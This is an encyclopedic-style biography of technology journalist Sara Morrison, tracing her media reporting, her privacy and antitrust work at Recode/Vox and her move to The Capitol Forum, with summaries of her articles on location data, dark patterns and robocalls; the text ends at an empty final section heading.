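# Sara Morrison: career and reporting on technology, privacy and regulation

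## Education and early career in media reporting, 2012 to 2019

Sara Morrison is an American journalist who writes about technology companies and the laws that apply to them. She reports for The Capitol Forum on antitrust, the US law against monopolies and other restraints on competition. She was previously a technology reporter at Vox for four years. In journalism, a beat is the subject an editor assigns a reporter to cover continuously, and an explainer is an article that explains a law, technology or event to readers with no background in it.

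Morrison covered the media before she covered technology. From 2012 until at least 2018, she wrote mostly about newsrooms, including whom they hired, how they paid people and how they dealt with angry commenters. Technology often came up in this work because the internet was transforming the news business.

### Columbia and the Columbia Journalism Review

Morrison earned a B.A. from Wesleyan University, where she studied history and film, and then an M.S. from Columbia's journalism school, according to her biography at The Capitol Forum. The biography gives no years, but in *Burying the lede*, a Columbia Journalism Review post of October 11, 2012, she wrote that she had graduated from Columbia five months earlier, around May 2012. The post takes up a question that a journalism student had asked the radio host Ira Glass on Reddit: "Am I an idiot?" Glass thought not, depending on the school.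 Morrison agreed, but warned that even one of the best schools guarantees nothing to people who don't do their homework.

She was already writing for the Columbia Journalism Review, which covers and criticises the press. On September 12, 2012, it ran her post on whether Politico's Maggie Haberman quoted too much of other people's articles, and it published at least 60 more of her pieces by July 1, 2013. Many were short items on media news. Some were more personal, like the 2012 magazine essay *Taking the seen-it route*, which begins "Since I could talk, I have talked back to the television" and is about writing up television shows as a way into the profession.

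A fair number of her posts dealt with technology, including the Internet Archive's searchable database of television news, the meme that followed Google's premature release of its earnings, and the anniversary of the defeat of SOPA and PIPA, two US bills against online piracy. In December 2012 she wrote *The limits of Internet research*, which Mediagazer (2012), an aggregator of media news, summarised that day. Jack Stuef, a BuzzFeed contributor, had won praise for using online research to unmask a Twitter user who posted false information during Hurricane Sandy. BuzzFeed then ran a story attacking the cartoonist behind the web comic The Oatmeal, and the story contained a serious factual error. A large part of Morrison's later work at Recode dealt with what a stranger can work out about a person from scraps of data, and how badly this can go wrong.

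Morrison's bylines at Columbia Journalism Review stop on July 1, 2013 and start again on February 20, 2014. In April 2014 the magazine described her as a former assistant editor, so she had held a staff job there and left it. The gap in her bylines suggests that she left during that period, but she might instead have spent some of those months editing other people's copy. The bylines also don't show why she left.

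### Poynter and the report on IBT Media

By November 2013 Morrison was writing for TheWrap, an entertainment and media news site. Her archive there has no dates, but it includes articles on Typhoon Haiyan and on three well-known journalists leaving the New York Times on one day, both of which happened that month. She also wrote about Tribune Co.'s profits, Justin Timberlake's complaints about his critics, and new music features for Google Glass. Between November 27, 2013 and April 23, 2014, she published six articles at Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute. Poynter and Columbia Journalism Review both published articles by her on February 20, 2014, which suggests she was freelancing, though neither outlet's archive describes her terms of work.

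In the most substantial of the six, written for Poynter (2014), Morrison asked why new digital newsrooms, which had inherited no staff, were hiring so many white men. The article was prompted by the launch of Nate Silver's new version of FiveThirtyEight in March 2014. She interviewed Glenn Greenwald, a founder of The Intercept, and Eric Bates, executive editor of its parent company, First Look Media. She also exchanged emails with Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg, who had just started the technology site Re/code. Ezra Klein told her he was too busy building Vox to comment.

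Silver had told New York Magazine that men sent in 85 percent of FiveThirtyEight's applications. Morrison, drawing partly on Greenwald, argued that editors who couldn't find women to hire were looking in the wrong places. A search for national security reporters confined to the New York Times, the Washington Post and a few similar outlets will turn up mostly men, because those outlets employ mostly men to cover the subject. Greenwald had recruited people who had written for Alternet, Salon and Al Jazeera.

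Her best counterexample was Re/code, whose small staff had nearly as many women as men, although most technology writers were white men. She gave no full staff counts for any of the newsrooms, and much of her evidence was executives' descriptions of their own intentions. Greenwald promised that The Intercept would "shortly" be vastly more diverse, which nobody could check in March 2014. The article is an opinion piece, and in it Morrison mocked Klein's request for names of "young" candidates of color. Recode hired her in 2019, when it was already part of Vox, so she ended up working for both of the newsrooms she had compared.

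The next month, in Columbia Journalism Review's *IBT Media is allegedly breaking labor law* (2014), Morrison investigated whether the owner of Newsweek and International Business Times was breaking New York law by paying its staff once a month. Nine current and former employees, all ordinary salaried staff, told her that the company paid monthly. A spokesperson for the state Department of Labor told her that employers must pay manual workers weekly, can pay clerical and most other employees twice a month, and can pay only commission salespeople monthly. A first offence carried a fine of up to $1,000.

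Morrison also tried to find out whether management knew about the violation. Derneeka Cruse, who had resigned as human resources director two weeks earlier, said she had told management about it the previous August and that the company kept delaying a fix. She said executives paid attention only after the Department of Labor visited the offices. Morrison checked with the state and federal departments and reported that officials at both said they had no record of a visit. The company told her it was reviewing its payroll practices with lawyers and would correct any violations, but declined to discuss specific allegations.

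The monthly pay schedule is therefore well supported, but the claim that management knew depends on Cruse alone. Morrison mistakenly wrote that state law entitled the staff to pay every two weeks. The department had told her twice a month, which is 24 paydays a year instead of 26. Another writer reported in Columbia Journalism Review that IBT Media later pleaded guilty in a fraud case separate from the pay complaint.

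### Boston.com and the Nieman Reports features

Morrison's next known job was senior writer at Boston.com, according to her undated author biography at Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism. The title suggests a staff post. By April 2016, the podcast It's All Journalism was introducing her as a freelance writer and former senior writer at Boston.com. She most likely held the job between mid-2014 and early 2016.

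The podcast had invited Morrison to talk about *Covering the Transgender Community*, a January 2016 feature in Nieman Reports. Reporters had mostly written about one person's transition at a time, and in 2015 Caitlyn Jenner's had overshadowed the others. Morrison wanted to know how newsrooms could cover other transgender stories without insulting transgender people or losing readers who needed the basics explained. "If you're only writing about Caitlyn Jenner, you're basically missing everything else," she said on the podcast, according to Amber Healy's *Transgender coverage beyond Caitlyn Jenner* (2016).

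Morrison analyzed published stories with the people who had made them. In one case, three reporters at Fusion, a news site, had spent six months reporting on transgender women whom US immigration authorities were detaining with men. Some of the women had survived sexual assault, and their immigration status was insecure, so they had reasons to avoid the press. The reporters met one of them several times without a camera or notebook before she told her story.

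Data on transgender people was hard to get. A government report found that three of the 15 victims in substantiated cases of sexual abuse in immigration detention from October 2009 to May 2013 were transgender. Nobody could say how disproportionate that was, because the immigration agency told Fusion it had no count of its transgender detainees. The usual estimate of the country's transgender population, nearly 700,000 people, relied largely on surveys from two states.

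The feature also covers Garrett Therolf of the Los Angeles Times, who had profiled Alex Bergeron, a transgender Muslim who preferred the pronoun "they". Therolf got the copy desk's permission to use it, but found his draft confusing and went back to "he". He told Morrison he didn't know whether that was the right decision. Within months the Washington Post had changed its rules to allow the singular "they". The New York Times had invited transgender readers to post their own stories on its site, hoping for 50 by the end of the year, and received 40 on the first day. Morrison quoted transgender journalists and academics throughout, but she mostly relied on the reporters' descriptions of the people in the stories she examined.

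Technology is much more central to *The Future of Comments*, which Nieman Reports published in early 2017. Many news sites were closing their comment sections, and Morrison asked how the others could make theirs worth keeping. She opened with Alaska Dispatch News, which had a staff of 60 and no dedicated moderators. The paper had moved its comments to Facebook's system, hoping that real names would keep people civil. This did not work, and then fake Facebook accounts began posting weight-loss spam.

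The paper switched to Civil Comments, software that requires people to rate other users' comments for quality and civility before posting their own. It picks those comments at random, so nobody can vote up friends or vote down enemies. It flags users whose ratings stray too far from everyone else's, and comments whose ratings fall too low. More comments bring more ratings, so the system can grow without the newsroom hiring more moderators.

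The New York Times had the opposite problem. Its human moderators did the job well but could review only about 11,000 comments a day, so readers could comment on only about a tenth of its online articles. For years the moderators had tagged each rejected comment with a reason, and the Times and Jigsaw, a Google incubator, were now using those tags to train a machine-learning system to predict which comments a moderator would approve. Older filters mostly searched for bad words, while the new system was supposed to judge things like tone or whether a comment was off topic. Morrison explains all this in two paragraphs of the feature, assuming no technical knowledge, about three years before she was writing explainers for Recode.

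Morrison's reporting offered little evidence of how well these systems worked. The Times had yet to put its system into use. David Hulen, the Alaska paper's editor, judged Civil Comments partly by the kind replies to a single story, about a man looking for his birth parents. Morrison also reported that Willamette Week, a paper in Oregon, had dropped the software after six months because comments and engagement fell. Her firmest figures were about the problem itself. The Guardian had analysed 70 million comments and found that its moderators had blocked 1.4 million, or 2 percent. Of the ten writers who received the most abuse, eight were women and the other two were black men. The ten who received the least were all men. Morrison concluded that software could lighten the moderators' work, but that journalists would have to join the conversations under their own articles. She cited a 2014 study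 that found uncivil comments were 15 percent less likely when journalists did this.

She wrote her next feature with Eryn Carlson. The Nieman Reports author page lists *Reinventing Local TV News* under Morrison's name, but the Nieman Journalism Lab's version of April 19, 2018, *Reinventing local TV news might require going over the top*, credits both writers, with Carlson first (Carlson and Morrison, 2018). They asked how local stations could attract younger viewers, and cited Pew Research Center figures to show why stations were worried. The share of American adults who often got news from local television fell from 46 to 37 percent between 2016 and 2017. Among people under 30 it was 18 percent. In a 2017 survey, 63 percent of stations said they were trying to reach younger people, but most of them meant only that they used social media.

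Carlson and Morrison looked for exceptions. Reporters at WEWS in Cleveland spent months obtaining the city's database of street grades, then asked viewers to grade their own streets. The two sets of grades often differed. Some streets in the database did not exist, and the city had repaved good roads where council members lived ahead of much worse ones. After the series, Cleveland said it would change its repaving policy and spend more. In Denver, KUSA had replaced its 6 p.m. newscast with a looser show built around its host, Kyle Clark. Ratings fell slightly, but the station's internal figures showed that 70 percent of the audience was new to that broadcast.

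The feature also covers corporate consolidation, which Morrison later reported on full time. Five companies owned 37 percent of local stations in 2016, and the largest, Sinclair, was seeking federal approval to buy Tribune's stations for nearly $4 billion. The article has two bylines, so it is unclear which reporter covered that part.

Morrison's job at Vocativ, a digital news outlet, seems closest to what she did next, but it is the least documented. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalists' job moves, described her work there as covering "technology's impact on the world" but gave no dates or title. Her Nieman Reports biography lists The Atlantic Wire, The Atlantic's news site, as an outlet that had published her work, also without dates. Other biographies add Jezebel, the Guardian and Fast Company, but they give no dates either, and none of them covers the twenty months between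 the local television feature and her start at Recode in December 2019.

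## Work at Recode and Vox, and the move to The Capitol Forum

Morrison started at Recode, the technology section of Vox.com, in December 2019 and stayed almost four years. Later biographies and announcements give her employer as Recode, Recode/Vox or Vox, but these all refer to the same job.

### How Recode became part of Vox

Recode grew out of All Things Digital, a technology site that began inside The Wall Street Journal in 2007. Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg left the Journal six years later to start their own version of the site and its profitable conferences (Benton, 2024). *Vox is retiring the Recode brand* (Roush, 2023) dates the launch to January 2014. Vox Media, which owns Vox.com, bought Recode in May 2015, according to Fortune's *Online publisher Vox acquires tech news site Recode* (2015). For the next four years the two sites had the same owner but separate newsrooms.

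The Recode site's audience then fell from 2.77 million visitors in September 2017 to 1.36 million in September 2018, according to figures from the measurement firm comScore that Nieman Lab reported that November. Vox Media, Recode's parent company, replied that the audience for Recode's podcasts, newsletters and conferences had grown. Vox Media was also on course to miss its 2018 revenue target by about 15 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Recode is moving to Vox.com*.

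Swisher announced the move to Vox.com on November 1, 2018. In Recode's *Turn and face the change* (2018), she argued that Silicon Valley now affected almost everything, so coverage of it should reach general readers as well as industry insiders. She did not mention the lost visitors. Recode's staff would report to Vox's editor in chief, Lauren Williams, according to TVNewsCheck. Vox's founder, Ezra Klein, and Swisher made the case from Vox's side in an article quoted by Talking Biz News. They wrote that readers need context to follow the news, and that the decisions of a handful of West Coast companies increasingly supply that context.

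Vox Media completed the move at the start of May 2019. *Vox Media integrates Recode with flagship brand, four years after purchase* (Deighton, 2019) reported that the company combined the two staffs, put Recode's articles on Vox's site and renamed the section "Recode by Vox". A spokesperson told Deighton that reporters would write less about "incremental Silicon Valley business changes" and more about how tech companies affect society, politics and culture. Morrison had done similar reporting at Vocativ.

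Recode and Vox had already shared a newsroom for seven months when Morrison arrived. They merged before 2021, when Vox gave her a new beat.

### Open Sourced

Recode hired Morrison for Open Sourced, a project on personal data, algorithms and AI that it launched on December 10, 2019. In the launch announcement, Recode (2019) argued that most people understood neither AI nor digital privacy, and that hype and fear had taken the place of understanding. It said people used free services without knowing what data they gave up, who received it or what happened to it. Recode wanted to explain the benefits as well as the risks, so that readers could make informed choices and demand more of technology companies and the politicians who regulate them.

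According to the announcement, Recode planned to rewrite its own privacy policy in plain English and explain cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize and track visitors. It would also cover facial recognition, software that screens job applications, and political ads aimed at narrow groups of voters before the 2020 election.

Nieman Lab's *As it settles into Vox, Recode is starting a new project* (2019) reports that Morrison's beat was personal data and privacy, while Rebecca Heilweil, who joined at the same time, covered AI and algorithms. Joss Fong and Cleo Abram, who had worked on Vox's Netflix and YouTube shows, made videos about personal data. Morrison's own articles about AI therefore fell outside her first assignment.

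The money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar had also founded First Look Media, whose executive editor Morrison had interviewed for Poynter. The funding was for one year, and Vox would not disclose the terms. Recode said that Open Sourced was "editorially independent" and that Recode's own journalists produced all its content.

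That statement is a promise by the organization that took the money, and outsiders can't check it because they haven't seen the agreement. Blair Hickman, Vox's director of audience, told Nieman Lab that Recode and the Omidyar Network had begun discussing what such coverage could look like by May 2019, months before the launch. The funder therefore took part in early conversations about the general idea, but neither account of the launch gives any sign that it had a say over Morrison's articles.

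Recode also invited readers to join the Open Sourced Reporting Network, an email list it would use to ask for help with stories. It first asked for their biggest questions about the technology they used every day. It also wanted to hear about odd experiences, such as an ad that suddenly kept appearing or a map app that already seemed to have someone's destination.

Hickman thought the project needed to involve many people because algorithms show different things to different people, so a reporter who opens Spotify or Facebook sees only one version of each. Lauren Katz, Vox's senior engagement manager, ran the list, and the team planned three surveys over the year to find out whether readers understood the subject better.

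The method's weakness was that volunteers would come mostly from Vox's existing audience. Technology affects people differently depending on their race, gender and income, and Hickman didn't yet know how representative the group would be. She was considering partnerships with publications that had more diverse readers. A reporter can get good questions and leads from a list like this, but can't use it to measure how common a problem is. Both accounts of the network date from launch day and describe plans, so they don't establish how many of Morrison's stories began with a reader.

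### Editors and the Recode Daily podcast

Samantha Oltman ran Recode when Morrison arrived. Vox had hired Oltman that spring from BuzzFeed News, where she was deputy tech and business editor and had edited stories about apps that misuse customers' personal data. She told Nieman Lab that people were apathetic about technology because it seemed mysterious to them, and that she hoped to show them decisions they could actually make.

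Oltman's responsibilities grew during Morrison's time at Vox. Vox made Oltman senior editor of Recode in January 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Oltman named Recode senior editor, Stewart named Vox senior correspondent*) and put her in charge of the science and climate teams as well four months later (Roush, 2022, *Oltman promoted to editorial director of Vox science, climate and Recode*). She left in June 2023 to help start a climate news company (Roush, 2023, *Oltman departs Vox for Good Luck Media*).

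Her deputy was Adam Clark Estes, whom Recode had hired from the technology site Gizmodo, according to Talking Biz News. He joined in 2020 and later became editor of Recode. According to a Vox memo reproduced in *Walsh and Estes take on new editorial roles at Vox* (Ahmed, 2023), that promotion came "soon" after he arrived, but Recode still called him deputy editor in May 2022. In May 2023 he became senior editor for technology and climate, on a team led by Bryan Walsh, a former foreign correspondent for Time.

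These announcements show who managed Recode's reporters, but not who edited Morrison's articles. The evidence is strongest for Oltman, who ran the section for most of her time there and was one of four editors who announced Morrison's promotion in 2021. Estes and Walsh held posts above Morrison's, but that doesn't prove either of them edited her work.

Estes did work with Morrison in another role. He and Rani Molla, a senior reporter, hosted the podcast Recode Daily, and Oltman was its executive producer. It came out five days a week, and many episodes were about ten minutes long and featured a reporter explaining an article they had written. Morrison appeared on February 23, 2022, to explain why Americans still got so many robocalls. Jon Ehrens produced the episode, and Recode ran it again on June 15. The episode notes name both hosts, so it is unclear which one interviewed her.

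The podcast's regular run ended on June 24, 2022. Recode's page at Apple Podcasts shows 541 episodes since 2019, but that probably overstates the show's size. Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about recode daily* lists the final episode under the name Reset, which suggests that Recode Daily took over an older podcast's feed. Recode also filled some days with repeats and episodes of other Vox podcasts.

### Promotion to the antitrust beat

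Vox promoted Morrison to senior reporter on October 27, 2021, a little less than two years after she joined. Her promotion was one of seven in the announcement, and her new beat was "antitrust scrutiny and regulation of Big Tech" (Vox, 2021). Shirin Ghaffary, also at Recode, got a narrower beat the same day, covering social media policy and how it connects with politics.

Morrison still covered subjects other than antitrust after that. Her episode on robocalls, which are mainly a problem of phone networks and fraud, came out four months later. The Capitol Forum's biography lists "antitrust, policy, and data privacy" as her subjects for her whole time at Vox, without dividing it into periods.

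In the announcement, Vox also gave the most quoted assessment of her work, calling her privacy stories "excellent" and praising her for writing "sharp, accessible pieces" on complicated subjects. Its examples were cybersecurity, the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Section 230, the 1996 legal provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The announcement is good evidence of her title, when she got it and what she covered, but weak evidence of the quality of her work, because Vox was congratulating its own staff and wrote just as warmly about the other six people promoted that day.

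Roush later copied the employer's praise almost word for word in *Vox/Recode taps Morrison to cover Big Tech regulation, antitrust*, without quotation marks or attribution, so it reads like a trade journalist's opinion. He used it again when he reported her layoff in 2023 and her next job in 2024. Anyone who finds the three posts separately could easily mistake one employer's compliment for three favorable reviews.

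### The end of the Recode name and the 2023 layoffs

Vox retired the Recode name on March 6, 2023. Vox (2023) explained that some readers had found its sub-brands confusing. It promised that the same reporters would stay and keep covering many of the same topics, including "the power struggle between Big Tech and Washington", which was Morrison's beat. It also planned more coverage of climate technology, American cities and AI. Morrison kept the same job, but her articles now appeared under Vox's name alone.

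Oltman left Vox in June. Peter Kafka, a media reporter who had spent 15 years at Recode and its predecessor, left for Business Insider that fall. Vox laid Morrison off at the end of November.

Stewart (2023) reported for Bloomberg on November 30 that Vox Media was cutting about 4 percent of its staff in its second round of layoffs that year. The cuts mainly affected design and technology positions and Vox.com. A spokesperson blamed "turmoil" in the advertising industry and the growing volatility of search and social platforms, which send readers to news sites.

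Vox had made itself more dependent on search in the years before. In an August 2021 memo, reproduced in *Vox announces three new promotions* (Ahmed, 2021), its leaders promoted Hickman partly for leading the site's "shift to SEO", or search engine optimization, the practice of writing and formatting articles to rank high in search results. A site that gets its readers this way can lose them when a search engine changes its rankings. Neither the memo nor Stewart's report gives traffic figures, so they can't show how much this dependence contributed to the cuts.

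Roush (2023), in *Vox tech reporter Morrison among those laid off*, reported on Friday, December 1, that Morrison had lost her job that week, which places the layoff between November 27 and December 1. The company gave reasons for the cuts as a whole but didn't explain why it chose her.

### The Capitol Forum

Morrison had a new job within about two months. *Capitol Forum hires Morrison to cover antitrust news* (Roush, 2024) reported on January 30 that she would start on February 12. She continued to cover antitrust, the subject Vox had given her in 2021, but for very different readers.

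The Capitol Forum sells news about regulation and competition to subscribers. Its *About us* page lists investors, law firms, policymakers and companies in the affected industries as customers. They might pay for early, detailed news of a government merger review, for example, because a lawsuit to block the deal could delay it considerably or make it collapse, and anyone who has bet money on the outcome wants to know how likely that is. The Capitol Forum says it investigates every major antitrust review it covers. It also calls itself the most accurate service of its kind, an advertising claim it gives no figures to support.

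At Vox, Morrison wrote articles that anyone could read, for people who might never have thought about antitrust law. Lawyers and investors who subscribe to The Capitol Forum already know the basics, so explainers are less useful to them than facts their competitors don't have.

As of April 2026, The Capitol Forum listed Morrison as a correspondent covering antitrust. Roush had called her a reporter shortly before she started, but it is unclear whether she was promoted or "correspondent" is just the company's usual title for the job.

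Her recent work is hard to find, presumably because most of it is behind The Capitol Forum's paywall. The company publishes some subscriber articles as samples under the heading *Editor's Picks*. In September 2026 these included reports that Apple could face a second fine under the European Union's digital markets rules, and that Paramount Skydance was negotiating with California's attorney general over its plan to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. An antitrust correspondent might write either story, but the list has no bylines, so it is unclear whether Morrison worked on them.

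## Articles and interviews on how personal data is collected and sold

Morrison's most detailed account of what happens to people's personal data is *The hidden trackers in your phone, explained*, which Recode published on July 8, 2020, as part of Open Sourced. It opens with an animated map by the company Tectonix that had spread widely online early in the pandemic. Orange dots crowd a Florida beach in March 2020, then scatter across the United States over the next two weeks. The narrator said this showed how far one gathering could carry the virus. Morrison used the map to explain how a company most people had never heard of could know where the beachgoers went.

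### From a weather app to a buyer

The location data came from a software development kit, or SDK, which is ready-made code that developers add to an app instead of writing a feature from scratch. For example, a developer who wants people to sign in with their Facebook accounts adds Facebook's login SDK. Morrison pointed out that an SDK isn't itself a tracker, but that most tracking in apps happens through one. Some SDKs send data back to the companies that made them, even when the app doesn't need this to work. Zoom's iPhone app had sent extra data to Facebook this way, which Zoom said was unintentional.

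Morrison's example was a weather app. Someone installs it and agrees to a location request that seems to be only for a local forecast. The developer has added a location company's SDK, which was free in exchange for user data or a share of advertising money. The SDK can now read the phone's location too. *Developers beware ad libraries betray your users location privacy* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that this is because Android has no separate location permission for SDKs. The SDK sends the location to its maker, usually with an identifier for the phone instead of the owner's name. The company combines this with data from other apps and sells or shares it.

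The people and organizations that received such data in 2020 used it in very different ways. X-Mode, a location company, supplied the data for the Tectonix map. Cuebiq, another location company, gave the New York Times data for articles about social distancing, a few months after the paper had examined Cuebiq's methods much more critically. The Wall Street Journal had reported that law enforcement was using purchased location data to help find undocumented immigrants. Mobilewalla, a data company, boasted that it could track protesters' phones and work out the protesters' age, gender and race.

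Morrison reported that X-Mode's SDK was in 300 apps, where 55 to 85 percent of users opted in to location tracking, and that Cuebiq's was in 180 apps, where 20 to 45 percent did. She didn't say how many people used these apps, so readers can't work out how many phones either company tracked. She also didn't explain why X-Mode's lowest rate was higher than Cuebiq's highest. The opt-in rates don't measure how many users understood what they were agreeing to.

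Both companies told her that they had always cared about privacy, that they obeyed the law, and that they could learn useful things from the data while protecting the people in it. Companies that make SDKs usually add that their data doesn't personally identify anyone. Norman Sadeh, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was unconvinced because data brokers, which collect or buy personal data and sell it, "basically reassemble all this data, and they're pretty good at it." Sean O'Brien, who ran the Yale Privacy Lab, said that the developer of a hastily built app might not know what code was in it.

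For the explainer, Morrison mainly interviewed privacy specialists and location company executives. She credited the Journal and the Times for the reporting on sales to law enforcement and the investigations of location data. She used the weather app as an illustration and didn't describe testing a real one to see what it sent and to whom.

### Law or the market

Morrison wrote that many privacy experts saw well-made legislation as the only real way to regulate the location tracking industry. The location companies said they welcomed it. Joshua Anton, X-Mode's founder, compared the situation to the early 2000s, when Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial email, and hoped his company would have a say in the new laws.

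O'Brien thought the tracking had started for financial reasons and would end for them too. He argued that advertisers had paid Facebook for targeted ads for a decade and were now leaving because they hadn't got the returns they paid for. Morrison cited research that partly supported this, which found that targeted ads were only slightly more valuable to brands than other ads, and might be worth less once a company counted fees, compliance costs and lost trust.

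She also gave the counterexample of Twitter, which said its advertising business had suffered in 2019 because it had to collect less data. That shouldn't have happened if targeting was nearly worthless. Later evidence also goes against O'Brien, at least for location data. EFF found that the advertising company InMobi was still telling developers in 2026 that ads sold with location data usually earn more.

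Whitney Merrill, a privacy lawyer, warned Morrison that if giving users more control means making them click through 20 permission requests, they will get tired of it. Morrison still advised readers to limit ad tracking in their settings and to share their location only with apps that needed it, but she said most privacy experts thought it was impossible to stop tracking completely.

### The priest and the Grindr data

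A year later, Morrison wrote for Recode about a church official who lost his job because of this kind of data. On July 20, 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, reported that the top administrator of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops had regularly used Grindr, an LGBTQ dating app, and visited gay bars. He had resigned just before the story came out. The Pillar based its report on phone location records that it said it had obtained from a data vendor. Morrison also discussed the case on the Recode Daily episode *A priest's cautionary tale in dating and data privacy* (2021).

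Such records carry no names, but each phone keeps the same identifying number throughout. Someone who knows where a particular man lives and works can look for a phone that is at the first address at night and at the second on weekdays. Many phones pass through one of these places, but very few are regularly at both. A few more known locations, such as a relative's house or a meeting he attended, can narrow the search to one phone. The other records with that number then show where else he went.

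The Pillar appears to have identified a Catholic priest from phone location data, according to Carlisle's *How the Alleged Outing of a Catholic Priest Shows the Sorry State...* (2021) in TIME. It matched him to a phone used at the conference's headquarters and staff residence, at meetings he attended, at his family's lake house and at an apartment in his hometown. Morrison preferred to call such data "de-identified" rather than "anonymized" because a buyer can often work out whose it is.

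The source of The Pillar's data is unclear. Grindr told Carlisle that it didn't believe it was the source, and that it had never sold anonymized user data to brokers. But brokers can get data about an app's users without buying it from the app. When an app has space for an ad, advertising companies can auction that space within moments, and may send the user's location to thousands of possible bidders. EFF explained that brokers have joined these auctions to collect the data.

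Until 2020, Grindr routinely sent users' locations to the exchanges that run such auctions, according to the New York Times article *Catholic Officials on Edge After Reports of Priests Using Grindr*. The Pillar's data covered 26 weeks in 2018 and another 26 in late 2019 and early 2020. Morrison noted in her article that Grindr's privacy policy said it had shared locations with advertisers until April 2020. She asked the company which SDKs it used but got no answer. The dates are consistent with the records coming from Grindr but don't prove it. The priest later sued the company, according to The Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says* (2024).

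### Morrison's views and The Pillar's critics

Morrison gave her own opinions most directly when Brandy Zadrozny, host of the public radio program On the Media, asked her about the ethics of the case. "I don't think the ethical line was crossed by the journalists," she said. She thought the fault lay in the data existing at all, and in people not knowing who collected it. She said The Pillar's position was that the priest had consented, but she answered that companies always tell users their data is anonymous, so people can reasonably expect it to be.

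She also thought self-regulation by companies was not enough. Apple and Google forbid apps to sell precise location data, but she said they "are not the police". Law enforcement sometimes buys such data instead of getting a warrant. She wanted "real laws" and mentioned those of the European Union, California, Virginia and Colorado.

Morrison said that explaining how data collection worked was one of the things she struggled with most as a privacy reporter. One difficulty was that people can't see the harm. They can see someone following them down the street, she said, but the only sign of data collection may be an ad for something they just bought. This may be why her explainers so often start with something the reader has seen or heard, like a viral map, a pop-up or a phone call about a car warranty.

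Carlisle reported that Catholic and LGBTQ advocates condemned The Pillar's report as homophobic for treating the use of a dating app as evidence of "serial sexual misconduct". The Pillar's JD Flynn argued that when church leaders secretly break their vow of celibacy, they contribute to a culture of secrecy that can also hide child abuse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) summarized his argument and replied that ethical aims don't guarantee ethical outcomes. The Pillar said it wasn't suggesting that this priest had behaved inappropriately with minors.

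In *Outed by Your Own Cell Phone*, the think tank New America made the more specific objection that the story had exposed one man's broken vow without revealing any abuse or institutional cover-up. It warned that if the public accepted reporting like this, there would be more of it.

Morrison's answer doesn't really meet this objection, because the data trade can be at fault for offering the records and a newsroom can still be wrong to use them. The best argument for her emphasis is that journalists are only a few of the possible buyers, and a stricter code of journalism ethics wouldn't affect the others. In her Recode article, she also criticized The Pillar for wrongly equating homosexuality and the use of dating apps with pedophilia.

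### Government purchases of location data

Morrison had written about government buyers earlier, in *A surprising number of government agencies buy cellphone location data*, which Vox published on December 2, 2020. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which collects articles for defense lawyers, lists her as the author. On the same day, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2020) announced that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general would investigate the department's Customs and Border Protection agency for tracking phones without warrants. Morrison was following up earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal on law enforcement's use of such data.

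The inspector general reported in September 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had all broken federal law in buying and using location data. One employee had used it to track coworkers. ICE officials had tried to avoid privacy requirements by claiming the data was "anonymized", the same argument Morrison's sources had rejected in 2020. This summary comes from a letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), in which members of Congress sought a second investigation because ICE had apparently resumed buying location data.

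### Dark patterns, Apple's tracking prompt and robocalls

In April 2021 Morrison wrote *Dark patterns, the tricks websites use to make you say yes, explained*. A dark pattern is a design that pushes users towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Morrison's example was a pop-up in which Instagram asked people to let it use their activity in other apps and on websites for a "better ads experience". The button for more personalized ads was bright blue, while the one for less personalized ads was almost as dark as the background. Instagram also wrote "activity" and "personalized" instead of "tracking" and "targeting".

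Anyone could check this example by opening the app. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Morrison that the internet made such designs much more harmful and harder to notice. She also said that understanding their effects would help the agency plan its strategy. California and Washington state were already considering rules against these designs.

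In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to show a pop-up asking permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets trackers recognize the same phone in different apps, and the phone now sends it only if the owner agrees. Recode assessed the results a year later in *The winners and losers of Apple's anti-tracking feature* (2022). Morrison probably wrote the article, since the subject was part of her beat, but 9to5Mac's *Meta blasts App Tracking Transparency as 'Apple's harmful policy' one year after policy start* credited it only to Recode.

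Most estimates suggested that a majority of users had refused tracking, but tracking continued. A tracker can identify a phone by combining details like its model, settings, carrier and internet address. Apple forbids this "fingerprinting", but has no technical way to prevent it. Companies can also still target ads on their own platforms using what people do there, which helps those that already have the most data, especially Google and Amazon. The founder of a skin care brand told Recode that his Facebook ads used to bring back five or six times what he spent and now barely broke even. He was only one advertiser, but his experience is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's view that targeted ads had never paid off.

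Morrison's February 2022 article on robocalls, *Why in the year of our lord 2022 am I still getting robocalls???*, is more personal and funnier than the others. Internet calling had made it cheap to call huge numbers of people and easy to fake caller ID. The government's latest remedy was a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which phone companies attach a digital signature to each call to confirm the caller's number. It didn't work on older networks or cover text messages, and many small companies didn't have to use it yet. Scammers could also get around it by buying real numbers in bulk.

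Nobody knew how many robocalls there were. One company estimated that Americans got almost 80 billion in 2021, and another estimated about 50 billion. Both sell anti-robocall services, so they stood to benefit if the problem looked large.

This article also contains Morrison's clearest firsthand investigation. She ignored the official advice and pressed 1 on a call about an extended warranty for her car. A "specialist" named the company she supposedly worked for, then hung up when Morrison asked too many questions. The company existed and sold such products, so Morrison phoned it twice and left her number for a man who was never available. She had only the specialist's word that the company was involved, so she didn't establish who was behind the call.

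The article also gives reason to doubt that laws can solve privacy problems. Unsolicited robocalls continued even though they were already illegal and regulators had fined and sued the people behind them. Anton had compared future location data laws to the CAN-SPAM Act, but Morrison wrote that people see less spam because email providers have become better at filtering it. A law might work better on location companies, however, because they are easier to find than anonymous scammers.

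### Location tracking and privacy law since then

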